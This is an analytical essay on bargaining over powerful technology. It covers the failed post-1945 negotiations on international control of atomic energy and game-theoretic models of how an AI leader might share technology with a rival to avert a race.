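From 1945 until August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It wanted the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic energy, under which an international body would own or supervise the mines, plants and laboratories needed to build a bomb. In one way, the United States was better placed to make demands than an AI leader facing China would be today, because the Soviet Union could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States could also offer to share its knowledge and get rid of its bombs. The talks still failed, and the Soviet Union built its own bomb.

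### From Stimson's memorandum to the Soviet test

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War, at first thought Washington could demand liberal reforms inside the Soviet Union in exchange for information about the bomb. By 11 September 1945 he had changed his mind. In his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), he concluded that Moscow would resent such a demand so much that making it would defeat its purpose.

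Stimson proposed instead that the United States approach Moscow directly, after consulting the British. The United States would stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to do the same, and would impound its existing bombs if all three promised never to use one without the others' consent. They might also share the commercial uses of atomic energy. Stimson worried about the manner of the approach as much as its terms. He warned that Soviet distrust would grow if Americans went on negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip".

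The foreign ministers of the main wartime allies began meeting in London on the day he dated the memorandum. James Byrnes, the US Secretary of State, had hoped the bomb would make the Soviet Union more accommodating. Vyacheslav Molotov, his Soviet counterpart, joked about whether Byrnes had a bomb in his pocket, and the meeting ended in early October without agreement. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Byrnes adopted a more cooperative policy after he saw that the bomb was not helping him negotiate.

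He did not take up Stimson's proposal, though Robert Patterson endorsed it in his *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*. Some who discussed it that September thought Stimson wanted to give the Soviets the bomb. Byrnes preferred a plan by Vannevar Bush, the government's wartime head of research, who wanted to work through the United Nations. Byrnes liked that this route let Washington put off dealing directly with Moscow on the substance, according to a history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to let a UN Atomic Energy Commission study the question, and he gave up little by doing so.

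The most detailed American plan came in March 1946 from a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants did much of the work. The committee did not believe that inspectors alone could police national atomic programmes. It wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own the uranium mines and run every plant with a military use. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no state would hold all of them if the system collapsed. The United States would give up its bombs last, and the committee did not say when the country would stop making them.

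Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present a plan to the UN. Baruch kept the Authority and the transfer by stages but toughened enforcement. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and said that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto the punishment. He wanted the Authority to survey the world's uranium and thorium as one of its first tasks. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its stockpile and hand over its know-how only once a control system was operating and the penalties were in place.

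Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded five days later by proposing the opposite sequence. States would first sign a ban on atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, then work out controls. Each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. OSTI's *international control* records that he later said Moscow could not accept Baruch's proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts".

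French, Dutch and Australian delegates tried to steer the talks towards technical questions, where agreement looked more likely, but the Americans kept returning to the veto. This was an odd issue to insist on. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and the Secretary of Commerce, Henry Wallace, all pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to act, or go to war, whatever the voting rules said.

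On 31 December 1946 the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, so the vote achieved nothing. Token debate dragged on, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

### How many bombs, and how much time?

The monopoly was much weaker than it looked. The table compares the official stockpile figures, from the Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* (1993), with the higher figures Gartner reports in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*. According to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002), planners estimated that defeating the Soviet Union would take about 400 bombs. The last column compares the official figure with that estimate.

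| Year | Bombs (official) | Bombs (Gartner) | Official figure as a share of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0.5% |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 2.3% |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 3.3% |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 12.5% |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 42.5% |

Even these numbers overstate the early arsenal's strength. According to a note in an official history hosted by the advocacy organisation ICAAD, the stock in spring 1947 consisted of parts for about seven bombs, none fully assembled. The armed forces also lacked teams to assemble them. Only specially altered B-29s could carry the bombs, and Air & Space Magazine's *How B-29 Crews Trained to Drop the Bomb* says the programme produced 65 in all.

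Secrecy kept most of this from American policymakers. In January 1946 a military planning committee assumed it had 196 bombs available, when the country had about seven. Truman did not learn the true number until 1947, and he was visibly shocked. Byrnes and Baruch therefore negotiated without being given an assessment of how strong their position was.

American officials also misjudged how long the monopoly would last. In September 1944 Bush and his colleague James Conant advised that other countries could catch up within four years. A year later Stimson estimated four to 20 years, and Baruch told the UN that another country might need "several years". Later official estimates were more optimistic. Bas and Coe report in *Arms Diffusion and War* (2012) that American intelligence expected a Soviet test by 1953 and saw only a small chance of one in 1951 or 1952. The American war plan Pincher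 assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956.

The shortest estimates were about right. Many of the longer ones were based on the belief that the Soviet Union had too little good uranium ore and industrial skill. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime Manhattan Project to build the bomb, wrote in 1948 that comparing Soviet industry with American was like comparing an oxcart with an automobile. The estimators did not know how much Soviet spies had learned. Groves had supported publishing the Smyth Report, a semi-technical official account of the project, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation.

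The Americans overestimated how long their monopoly would last. This probably made them worse bargainers, because a leader that expects to stay ahead for years can offer little and wait. Zaidi and Dafoe find that most policymakers looked no more than a decade ahead and felt sure they could stay in front for that long. When Baruch spoke, the intelligence consensus implied that the monopoly would last up to seven more years, but it lasted just over three.

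### Did the monopoly work as a threat?

Iran is one of the two crises usually used to test whether the atomic monopoly gave the United States leverage over Moscow. In early 1946 Soviet troops stayed in northern Iran past the date Moscow had promised to withdraw them, and then left in May. Truman later claimed to have sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of it. The United States had protested publicly and supported Iran's complaint at the Security Council. Iran's prime minister had also agreed to give Moscow an oil concession, which the Iranian parliament refused to ratify the following year. Moscow may therefore have left partly because of the offered concession. The bomb may also have influenced Stalin, but the withdrawal can be explained without it.

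In Berlin the monopoly looks more like a deterrent. The Soviet Union blocked the land and water routes to the city's western sectors in June 1948, when the United States had about 50 bombs. Washington sent B-29s to Britain, the type of bomber that had destroyed Hiroshima, although these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. Soviet forces did not shoot down the transport planes that supplied the city, and American bombs may have helped to protect them. But the bombs did not make Moscow reopen the routes. It kept up the blockade for almost eleven months and lifted it only after the airlift had got Berlin through the winter.

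According to Bas and Coe, the Soviet Union took care not to provoke a war before it had the bomb, but it still tightened its control over Eastern Europe. Once it had the bomb, it became bolder, and in 1950 it backed North Korea's invasion of the South. This pattern fits the usual view that compelling a rival to change course is harder than deterring it.

Stalin tried to act as though the bomb did not frighten him. The historian David Holloway writes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* that Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly. In October 1946 Molotov told the UN General Assembly that the other side might find atomic bombs too, "and perhaps something else". Defiance made sense even if Moscow was privately worried, because giving way once would have given Washington good reason to use the bomb as leverage again for its next demand.

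#### Ultimatums and preventive war

Nobody in authority ever told Moscow to accept international control or face attack, but several prominent people wanted to. In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States tell Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic facilities attacked with atomic bombs. Bertrand Russell, a campaigner for peace for most of his life, called for the United States to threaten war, and Generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay favoured using force to keep the bomb out of Soviet hands. In a private note in June 1946, the month of Baruch's speech, Truman wrote about getting plenty of bombs and said to "drop one on Stalin".

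He did not do this, and the practical obstacles were large. American intelligence knew too little about Soviet atomic sites to choose targets. The sites were also widely scattered, so an attack would probably have started a general war. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home, and its planners expected the Red Army to overrun Europe and parts of Asia and hold them for at least a year. Zaidi and Dafoe give rough estimates of millions of Soviet deaths and hundreds of thousands or more among America's allies, but admit they lack a clear source. The American public was tired of war, and some officials thought an unprovoked attack was contrary to American principles.

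In effect, the Soviet Union had a deterrent before it had a bomb. It could not destroy American cities, but it could occupy Paris.

Bas and Coe think this is only part of the explanation, because American weakness was a choice. After 1950 the United States rebuilt its forces in about two years, and it could have done the same between 1946 and 1948. They suggest it didn't hurry because it thought it had time. In their model, the state with a monopoly weighs the costs of war against an expected loss of power, λ(p₁₀ − p₁₁). Here λ is the chance that the rival gets the weapon in the next period, p₁₀ is the monopolist's chance of winning a war now, and p₁₁ is its chance once both sides have the weapon.

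Suppose a Soviet bomb would cut America's chance of winning from 80 to 50 per cent. If American officials put the chance of a Soviet bomb next year at 5 per cent, waiting a year lowers their expected chance of winning by 1.5 percentage points. If they put it at 50 per cent, waiting lowers it by 15 points. Preventive war therefore looks most attractive just before the rival succeeds, which gives the rival a strong reason to hide its progress. The Soviet Union hid its progress and tested its first bomb while American officials still believed that the dangerous years lay ahead.

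Bas and Coe concede that their model cannot show whether the costs of war alone would have ruled it out. Either way, the United States never made an explicit threat to secure international control. The case therefore tests how much pressure an unspoken threat can exert, and there is no sign that this one moved Moscow on international control.

### What would Moscow have received, and when?

The proposals differed mainly in who had to move first.

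| Proposal | What Moscow would have to do early | What would happen to American bombs | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimson, September 1945 | Stop work on a bomb | Impounded as part of the initial bargain | None specified |
| Acheson–Lilienthal, March 1946 | Disclose its atomic facilities in stages | Given up in the last stage | Cooperation and early warning of cheating |
| Baruch, June 1946 | Open its uranium and thorium deposits to a survey | Given up once controls worked | Punishment that no state could veto |
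| Gromyko, June 1946 | Promise not to make a bomb | Destroyed within three months | Each state's own laws, with the veto kept |

None of these plans would have given Moscow a bomb. Under Baruch's plan, Moscow could expect scientific information, help with peaceful uses, and eventually a world without American atomic weapons, which was by far the most valuable benefit but would come last. Stalin had also begun a crash programme in August 1945 that would end the monopoly without an agreement.

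Baruch left the length of the stages to be set in the treaty. If the treaty had taken effect at the start of 1947 and the stages had taken three years in total, the United States would have given up its bombs in January 1950, four months after the Soviet Union tested its own. If they had taken two years, the monopoly would have ended about eight months before the Soviet test. International control would have left neither side with a bomb, while the Soviet test left both with one, so a government that wanted its own bomb would have had little reason to prefer international control.

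Meanwhile, the Soviet Union would have had to make its concessions at the beginning. Wallace told Truman that it had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. Since Washington would have given up almost nothing by then, it could have withdrawn and kept the information.

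American planners could not pick targets for a preventive strike because they did not know where the Soviet atomic facilities were. Inspectors would have found out, so Moscow could reasonably fear that the first stage of the settlement would give the United States the targets it lacked. Moscow also had political objections. Stalin opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country, where their presence might weaken the regime. A Soviet scientific adviser expected that any international authority would in practice be American, because the United States and its allies dominated the UN.

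One part of the American plans might have been worth more to Moscow. The Authority would have distributed its plants around the world, possibly including some on Soviet territory. Baruch warned that a country which seized one could build a bomb within 12 months, while starting from scratch would take several years. A Soviet government that distrusted the Americans could have treated such a plant as insurance against their cheating. Baruch, however, cited the risk of seizure as a reason why punishment had to be swift.

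Soviet diplomacy shifted a little in the autumn of 1946. In October the same scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned Molotov that their position was weak because the Soviets seemed to oppose any verification at all. Stalin then told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and in November he let Molotov propose permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. Holloway does not take this as evidence that Stalin or Molotov thought an agreement possible or even desirable, since both also had an interest in appearing reasonable while rejecting the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by the middle of 1946 the Truman administration had lost whatever hope it had in international control and was negotiating for propaganda.

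### Four explanations for the failure

The shortage of bombs explains why a threat would have been hard to carry out, but it explains the Soviet refusal less well. By official figures, the American stockpile grew nearly twentyfold between 1946 and 1949, yet Moscow did not soften its position. In November 1948, a draft directive for Soviet diplomats still described quotas on atomic production as useless without a ban on the weapons themselves. But the United States kept the size of its arsenal secret, so the extra bombs could add pressure only to the extent that Moscow knew or guessed about them.

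Others blame the offer. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that a rival is unlikely to find any proposal fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) also thinks that the prospect of even a brief lock-in counted against the plan, as did its limits on Soviet sovereignty. Stimson's terms were better for Moscow on both points, but they gave Washington no way to check whether Soviet scientists had stopped.

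Mistrust is hard to separate from the quality of the offer, because the order of the stages would have mattered much less between states that expected each other to finish them. By 1946 the two governments had quarrelled over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran, and Washington knew about Soviet atomic espionage. In the earlier inequality, s is the chance that the leader would honour its offer. Moscow's estimate of s was low, and the early survey gave Moscow a concrete reason to keep it low.

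The remaining possibility is that Stalin wanted a bomb and would have refused any deal that stopped him from getting one. He began his crash programme before the United States had made any proposal. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb. This is strong testimony from a participant, but Gromyko added that Stalin well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. That weakens the testimony as evidence that Stalin's aims were fixed, because a leader willing to forgo a bomb only in return for real American disarmament would also have rejected Baruch's proposal.

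Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. They struggle to imagine any monitoring scheme that would have given the United States enough information without looking to the Soviet Union like a threat to its existence. They also doubt that clearer or better-informed policymaking would have saved the talks. Success would have required something as drastic as Stalin's death in 1945, or a Soviet Union content to be the junior power. On this evidence, Soviet aims and the fear of inspection seem to be the most important causes. A better offer probably would not have made refusal less likely, though it might have made it more embarrassing.

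This is only one case, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn against treating its outcome as the main evidence, since one large shock could have changed it. They also have far better sources for American decisions than for Soviet ones. The failure shows that a monopoly does not guarantee a settlement. But Truman never made an early offer on equal terms or issued an ultimatum, so the case cannot show what either would have done.

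The failure of the atomic monopoly to bring international control is fairly discouraging evidence about compellence. The United States could not impose control on a country that had no nuclear weapons, and an AI leader would have to impose its terms on one that can retaliate with hundreds of them. The case is weaker evidence about inducement, partly because nobody in 1946 knew what the peaceful benefits in Baruch's offer would be worth commercially. AI is already a major commercial technology, so a leader could offer access that its rival would find useful immediately, before an inspection system was finished.

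## What gap makes a technology-sharing bargain possible?

Baruch's plan would have rewarded Moscow only after it had made its concessions. A leader could instead keep sharing some of its technology for as long as the rival holds back. In a preliminary draft, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) work out when such a bargain would hold with nobody to enforce it. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency because the trade resembles the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers civilian nuclear technology to states that forgo nuclear weapons.

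Whether the bargain holds depends on the gap between the two sides, and a bigger lead does not always make it easier.

### How the bargain works

In the model, two states build up basic AI knowledge, counted in discoveries, and the leader starts G discoveries ahead. In each period, each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1 and yields a discovery with probability ν. Transformative AI, a breakthrough that permanently changes the strategic position, takes an unknown number of discoveries to reach. Each discovery that is new to both states has probability θ of reaching it. At the end of each period, the state that is ahead can share any amount of its extra knowledge with the other.

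A discovery is worth α in every later period. A state that has it alone gets all of α, but once both have it, each gets α/2, so sharing a discovery transfers α/2 per period from the leader to the rival. The first state to reach transformative AI gets τ in every later period, and the other loses κ. In each period, a state doing research has a probability φ of causing a failure, such as an accident, that lowers both states' payoffs by λ. The rival avoids this risk when it uses knowledge the leader has already tested.

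Under the deal, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the rival one older discovery, which keeps the gap at G. It shares nothing when it makes the discovery that brings transformative AI. If the leader ever fails to share as agreed, or the rival ever does research, the deal ends and both return to competing permanently, a punishment game theorists call a grim trigger.

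Both sides can gain from this bargain. The rival receives discoveries almost as fast as it would have made them, without paying for the research. The leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and there are fewer accidents because only one state is experimenting. But the rival gives up the main prize, and the deal does not compensate it for losing.

### When does a large lead help?

Stafford and Trager call it the "Hopeless Laggard" effect when a rival stops racing because it is too far behind. They find that this happens only when ordinary discoveries are worth fairly little. If they are worth very little, a distant rival drops out by itself and the leader doesn't have to share anything. If they are worth somewhat more, even a distant rival would keep researching, but the leader will share technology to stop it, provided the rival's accidents would do enough damage.

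When ordinary discoveries are worth more than that, a large gap no longer prevents a race. The rival gains from catching up on ordinary technology even if it has almost no hope of winning, and a leader that is far ahead risks too little in a race to keep sharing. A deal then requires a gap large enough that the rival prefers free technology to gambling on winning, but small enough that the leader prefers sharing to risking a loss. This is the "Goldilocks" effect. If discoveries are worth even more, no gap makes a deal possible.

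Stafford and Trager prove the Hopeless Laggard result, but the Goldilocks result relies partly on numerical computation. The conditions for the Goldilocks result are that ordinary discoveries have a middling value, that discoveries come often, that any one discovery is unlikely to bring transformative AI, and that a great deal depends on who gets it first.

### A worked example

The paper illustrates the Goldilocks effect with these numbers.

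| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Value today of a benefit of 1 next period | 0.95 |
| ν | Chance that a period of research yields a discovery | 0.4 |
| θ | Chance that a new discovery brings transformative AI | 0.1 |
| λφ | Expected loss to each state from one state's failures, per period of research | 0.25 |
| α | Total value of a discovery per period | 0.9 |
| τ | Winner's gain per period from transformative AI | 1 |
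| κ | Loser's cost per period | 4 |

With these numbers, the rival would race however far behind it was. Rediscovering something the leader already knows gives the rival 0.45 per period from the next period onwards, which is worth 0.95 × 0.45/0.05, or 8.55, today. A 0.4 chance of that is worth about 3.4, while a period of research costs the rival 1 and adds 0.25 in expected accident losses.

Stafford and Trager report which side would defect at each gap. Solving the model with their numbers gives the payoffs that produce this pattern. Each payoff is a side's expected future gain beyond what its present knowledge already earns. The leader's payoffs apply when it has just made a discovery and must decide whether to share it.

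| Gap | Rival's chance of winning a race | Rival's payoff: deal / race | Leader's payoff: deal / race | Who defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −2.4 / 1.7 | 28.2 / 24.9 | Rival |
| 2 | 24% | −2.4 / −4.7 | 28.2 / 27.3 | Neither |
| 3 | 17% | −2.4 / −8.2 | 28.2 / 28.7 | Leader |
| 4 | 12% | −2.4 / −10.2 | 28.2 / 29.5 | Leader |

The deal's value to each side is the same at every gap, so only the value of racing changes. A rival one discovery behind has a better than one-in-three chance of winning, so it races. A rival two discoveries behind has a low enough chance that it prefers to accept the deal and get the technology.

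The leader shares its discoveries only if it would lose more by cheating than it would save. Withholding one discovery saves it 0.45 a period, worth 9 in all, but the deal then collapses and a race follows. At a gap of 2, the leader would lose 9.8 in that race through extra accidents and the risk of being beaten, so it shares. At a gap of 3, it would lose only 8.5, so it keeps the discovery.

### Why higher stakes can help

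If losing the race reduced a side's payoff by only 1 per period instead of 4, the rival would accept the deal at any gap, because it would have less to fear from letting the leader win. But the leader would also have less to fear, so it would never share, and the deal would fail at every gap. Higher stakes can therefore make a bargain possible by giving the leader a reason to keep it.

They also make the rival more eager to race. The table shows the effect of changing one number in the example. Stafford and Trager report the first two cases, and the others come from solving their model again.

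| Change to the example | Gaps at which both sides keep the deal |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Losing costs 1 a period | None |
| Losing costs 9 a period | 3 and 4 |
| A discovery is worth 0.6 a period | 2 to 5 |
| A discovery is worth 1.1 a period | None |
| Expected accident loss is 0.5 | 2 and above |
| Each new discovery has a 30% chance of bringing transformative AI | None |

When the penalty for losing is 9, the rival has to be further behind before it will settle, and the leader will still share at a larger lead. Less valuable discoveries widen the range of gaps that allow a bargain, because the leader gives up less by sharing. If discoveries were worth less than 0.5 per period, the leader would share at any lead, and below about 0.33 a rival far behind would give up without being offered anything.

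The last row is the most troubling for AI. When the breakthrough seems near, the rival expects only a few discoveries before it loses everything, so it refuses at any gap below 5. The leader refuses at any gap above 3, so no gap is acceptable to both. Because the model keeps θ fixed, it can't show when a deal made early would break down as the breakthrough approached, but it suggests that a leader should not wait until the breakthrough is near to make an offer.

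### Is that a modest lead?

In the example, the rival would need five periods on average to make the two discoveries that separate it from the leader, and the breakthrough is 25 periods away on average. The leader would still lose a race about one time in four. This lead is far from decisive, so the model supports the claim that a modest lead can be enough to induce a rival to settle.

It adds that a lead can be too small or too large for a bargain. A rival that is nearly level would rather race, and a leader that is too far ahead has no reason to keep sharing technology. A government that followed the advice to seek the largest possible lead might move past the range in which it could make a credible offer.

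The model does not give that range in months. If a period is one month, the rival is five months behind, but with a discount factor of 0.95, both governments then value a benefit a year away at only 54 per cent of its full worth. If a period is a year, the discount factor is more plausible, but the "modest" lead becomes five years.

This inducement also involves threats. Each side keeps the deal because the other would otherwise race. The rival's trust in the offer (s in the earlier inequality) stays high only while the rival could still do the leader some damage, so the offer's credibility depends as much on the rival's strength as on the leader's.

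### Why technology can work where cash cannot

If the leader paid its rival in cash to stop researching, the rival's knowledge would stand still while the leader's grew. In the example, ten periods of this would on average widen the gap from 2 to 6 and cut the rival's chance of winning a race from 24 per cent to under 6 per cent. The leader would become less and less willing to pay to avoid a race.

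Stafford and Trager show how this can undo the agreement from the start. If the rival would no longer find racing worthwhile beyond a certain gap, the leader could stop paying at that point without provoking a race. The rival would foresee this and start racing just before then. The leader would therefore stop paying a little earlier, the rival would race earlier still, and so on back to the first payment. One large payment at the outset would also fail, because the rival could take the money and race.

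Sharing technology avoids this because the rival keeps pace. The rival's threat to re-enter the race is as strong after 20 periods as after one, so the leader has the same reason to keep sharing.

Cash can work if discoveries are rare, because payments would then continue for so long that the rival may be content to collect them until they stop. Stafford and Trager find cases in which only cash works and others in which only technology does. Technology has the advantage when ordinary progress is fast but transformative AI is still a long way off.

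They also mention a third kind of payment, in which the leader lets the rival use its systems through an online interface without revealing how they work. This would probably work more like cash, because the rival would get the benefits without the knowledge that lets it remain a threat. The rival might learn something by distillation, but the leader would try to prevent that.

So the most durable offer is also the hardest to defend at home, because the leader has to keep its rival strong enough to be dangerous.

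### What if one side can cheat unseen?

Stafford and Trager test two versions in which one side can hide what it is doing. In one, the rival can do research in secret. It can't make full use of its discoveries without revealing them, and an accident would expose the research, but if the research goes badly it still receives the leader's technology. Sometimes the rival would gain by cheating, and the leader, expecting this, never agrees to share. But when transformative AI is likely to take a long time, or when accidents are likely or very harmful, the rival does better by accepting the technology and saving the cost of research.

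In the other version, the rival can't see whether the leader has made a discovery, so the leader could falsely claim to have nothing new to share. It helps to set a fixed schedule, under which the leader must share one discovery every so many periods whether or not it has made a new one. The gap then grows and shrinks over time, because the leader makes several discoveries in some intervals and none in others. If bad luck closes the gap completely, the leader has nothing to share, and the deal collapses even though nobody cheated.

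Deals are still possible in both versions for some values of the variables. That is encouraging for AI, where neither government could watch the other perfectly. But in each version only one side cannot see what the other is doing, whereas Washington and Beijing would both have reason to suspect hidden work.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

#### A gap that both sides know

In the example, the deal works at exactly one gap, so a small error about who leads and by how much could ruin it. Given the payoffs above, a rival two discoveries behind would refuse the deal if it thought the chance of being only one behind was above about 36 per cent.

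Better information would not necessarily help. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find that revealing capabilities has two opposing effects on the risk of disaster. It can lower the risk, they note, because a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into speed, and one that learns it is far behind may give up on the prize. But it can also raise the risk if states learn that they are close, which gives both a reason to hurry.

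People who fall behind don't always give up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players' positions in the race affected how much risk they took, and unsafe development was attractive as a way to catch up. The finding comes from exploratory analyses of a simplified game, and governments may behave differently from its players. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a rival far behind will drop out.

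#### A gap that stays the same

The deal keeps the gap constant by having the leader share one discovery for each new one it makes. In practice, the leader's work also leaks. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a gap that grows at the leader's speed, u, and shrinks at the speed of the follower's own research, a. The spread of the leader's advances also shrinks the gap, at a rate of d times its size. The gap therefore moves towards (u − a)/d.

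If the leader advances by 1 a month and the follower by 0.8, and a tenth of the gap leaks away each month, the gap moves towards 2. A gap of 6 would shrink to about 3.2 in a year, even though the leader was faster throughout. A lead that is too large for a deal today might shrink into the range where a deal is possible, but it might also shrink below that range. Leaks would continue during a deal, so a leader that wanted to keep its lead would have to share less than one discovery for each new one it made.

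#### Technologies that states can tell apart

The rival has to be able to use what it receives without doing the research it has promised to avoid. Stafford and Trager expect that a real agreement would allow some related work, as the nuclear regime does, but keep the rival away from the forbidden breakthrough. Katzke and Futerman think this is feasible for superintelligence, because a project to build it would probably look different from most civilian AI work and would not yet be part of the economy. But ordinary progress may be as hard to separate from forbidden progress here as it is when drawing red lines for sabotage.

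Treating knowledge as identical units also obscures what states share. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) criticises Trager and his colleagues' work on this point, arguing that knowledge consists of evidence and a way of interpreting it, so states can't simply hand it over like a commodity. Jeffrey Ding reaches a related conclusion from the history of nuclear safety assistance, finding that the features of the technology and the way assistance takes place matter as well as the motives for it. The United States shared complex nuclear safety technologies with Russia from 1994 to 2007, but withheld such technologies from China in the 1990s and later from Pakistan.

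#### Two players

A leader with one rival is certain to win once that rival stops, but a leader with two could persuade one to stop and still lose to the other. The rival that accepted would also be worse off, because it might lose to a state that had promised it nothing. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) allows for more participants and lets any two of them make a deal, but they have to agree on how to divide the gains and be able to check on each other without an outside arbiter.

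#### Nothing happens after the breakthrough

Stafford and Trager end the game when one side reaches transformative AI, and they leave out sabotage and war. The rival then suffers a loss of κ forever. A real rival could attack before the leader got there, and that possibility would give the leader another reason to share. The rival might also hope for better treatment once the leader had won.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models what happens after that point. The leading state signals how it would behave with a decisive advantage, and its rival decides whether to start a preventive war. If the rival doesn't, the leading state gains the advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. The rival's decision depends on its beliefs about the leading state's character, which play no part in the technology-sharing model.

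### Sharing the prize itself

The sharing deal gives the rival lesser technologies and leaves transformative AI to the leader. Tan considers dividing the main prize instead, and calculates how large the second state's share would have to be to stop both states from deploying AI before it was in their joint interest:

S* = (1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D)

Here D is the damage a catastrophe would do to each state. If the deployment cost I is 10 and the chance of safety π is 0.8, as in the earlier example, a D of 50 requires a share of one third. A D of 500 raises the share to about 48 per cent, and the share approaches half as D increases further.

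That is a much more generous offer than a stream of older discoveries. Tan also finds that a state has an extra incentive to go first if it believes its own AI is safer than its rival's. The incentive equals D times the difference in their chances of building safe AI. If D is 500 and a leader puts its own chance at 80 per cent and its rival's at 70, the extra incentive is 50. The two states in Tan's main model are equals, so the model doesn't show how large a lead the offer requires. It also assumes that the winner will deliver what it offered.

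*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) supports the view that the prize drives the race. A lab that speeds up gets all the benefit of its better odds of winning but bears only part of the added danger. If every lab had to move at the same speed, each would have the same chance of winning, and the prize would no longer be a reason to hurry.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning might join an equal treaty, and that if it wouldn't, the state behind could offer it concessions. Suppose the treaty is worth 1 to the leader and victory 1.5, defeat and catastrophe are worth nothing, and a race has a 20 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. If the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning when there is no catastrophe, its expected value from racing is 0.8 × 0.8 × 1.5,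 or 0.96. That is less than the treaty's 1, so it should sign. At 90 per cent, the expected value rises to 1.08, and the leader would need concessions to sign.

A leader might also want to share for commercial reasons. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites research suggesting that benefit-sharing could appeal to leading states that want a larger share of the world market. In the technology-sharing model, income from that larger share would reduce what the leader gave up with each discovery, so it could keep a deal at larger gaps.

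### Restraint without payment

In some recent models, rivals show restraint without any transfer. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two AI firms that can each race or pause while safety research advances at a steady pace. The risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone beyond what safety research can handle. In the cooperative outcome, the firm behind always races, while the leader pauses at a chosen point and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

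This reverses the roles in the technology-sharing deal, where the rival stops and the leader continues. Here the leader uses up its lead by taking time to be cautious, and doesn't try to trade it for anything.

Keeping pace with safety research is better than racing for two firms that start level at the edge of what is safe if the effective risk of disaster is at least (1 − g)(α − β). Here g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and α − β is the rate at which profits grow when both firms race. If safety research moves at half of top speed and profits would grow by 4 per cent a year, a 2 per cent annual risk is enough to make restraint the better choice. Firms race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high, but either pattern can last at intermediate levels. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a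 firm that cheats can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents the KU Leuven model in which a leader may pause while its rival sprints. Each state either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The result depends on the gap between the states, the advantage of winning and the cost of losing control. Racing is most likely to be the only stable outcome when the two states are nearly level, which is consistent with the rival's refusal at a gap of 1. A mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller. The model doesn't include payments, but a believable promise to share the benefits would reduce that advantage.

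## What is an AI offer worth to a rival that is catching up?

In the technology-sharing game, every discovery has a fixed value. In practice, an offer is worth less to a rival that will catch up sooner, and some benefits keep their value much longer than others.

### The value of a head start

Suppose a leader offers a system that would be worth b a year to its rival, which would otherwise build its own after T years. (In the earlier inequality, b was the value of the whole offer.) The rival gains b a year until T and nothing afterwards, because by then it would have had the system anyway. If it discounts the future at a rate r, a benefit t years away is worth e^(−rt) of its full amount today. Adding up the discounted benefits from now until T gives

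b(1 − e^(−rT))/r

If b is 100 and r is 5 per cent, a head start of four months is worth about 33, one year about 98 and three years about 279. A system that the rival could never build would be worth b/r, or 2,000.

Over a few years, discounting makes little difference, so the value is close to b times T. Late delivery reduces the value much more. If the leader hands over the system after six months, a one-year head start is worth 48 instead of 98, and a four-month head start is worth nothing.

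The formula leaves out what the rival would save by not building the system itself. These savings could make the offer worth more, but a rival that wants to stay independent may spend the money anyway.

### Access to a moving frontier

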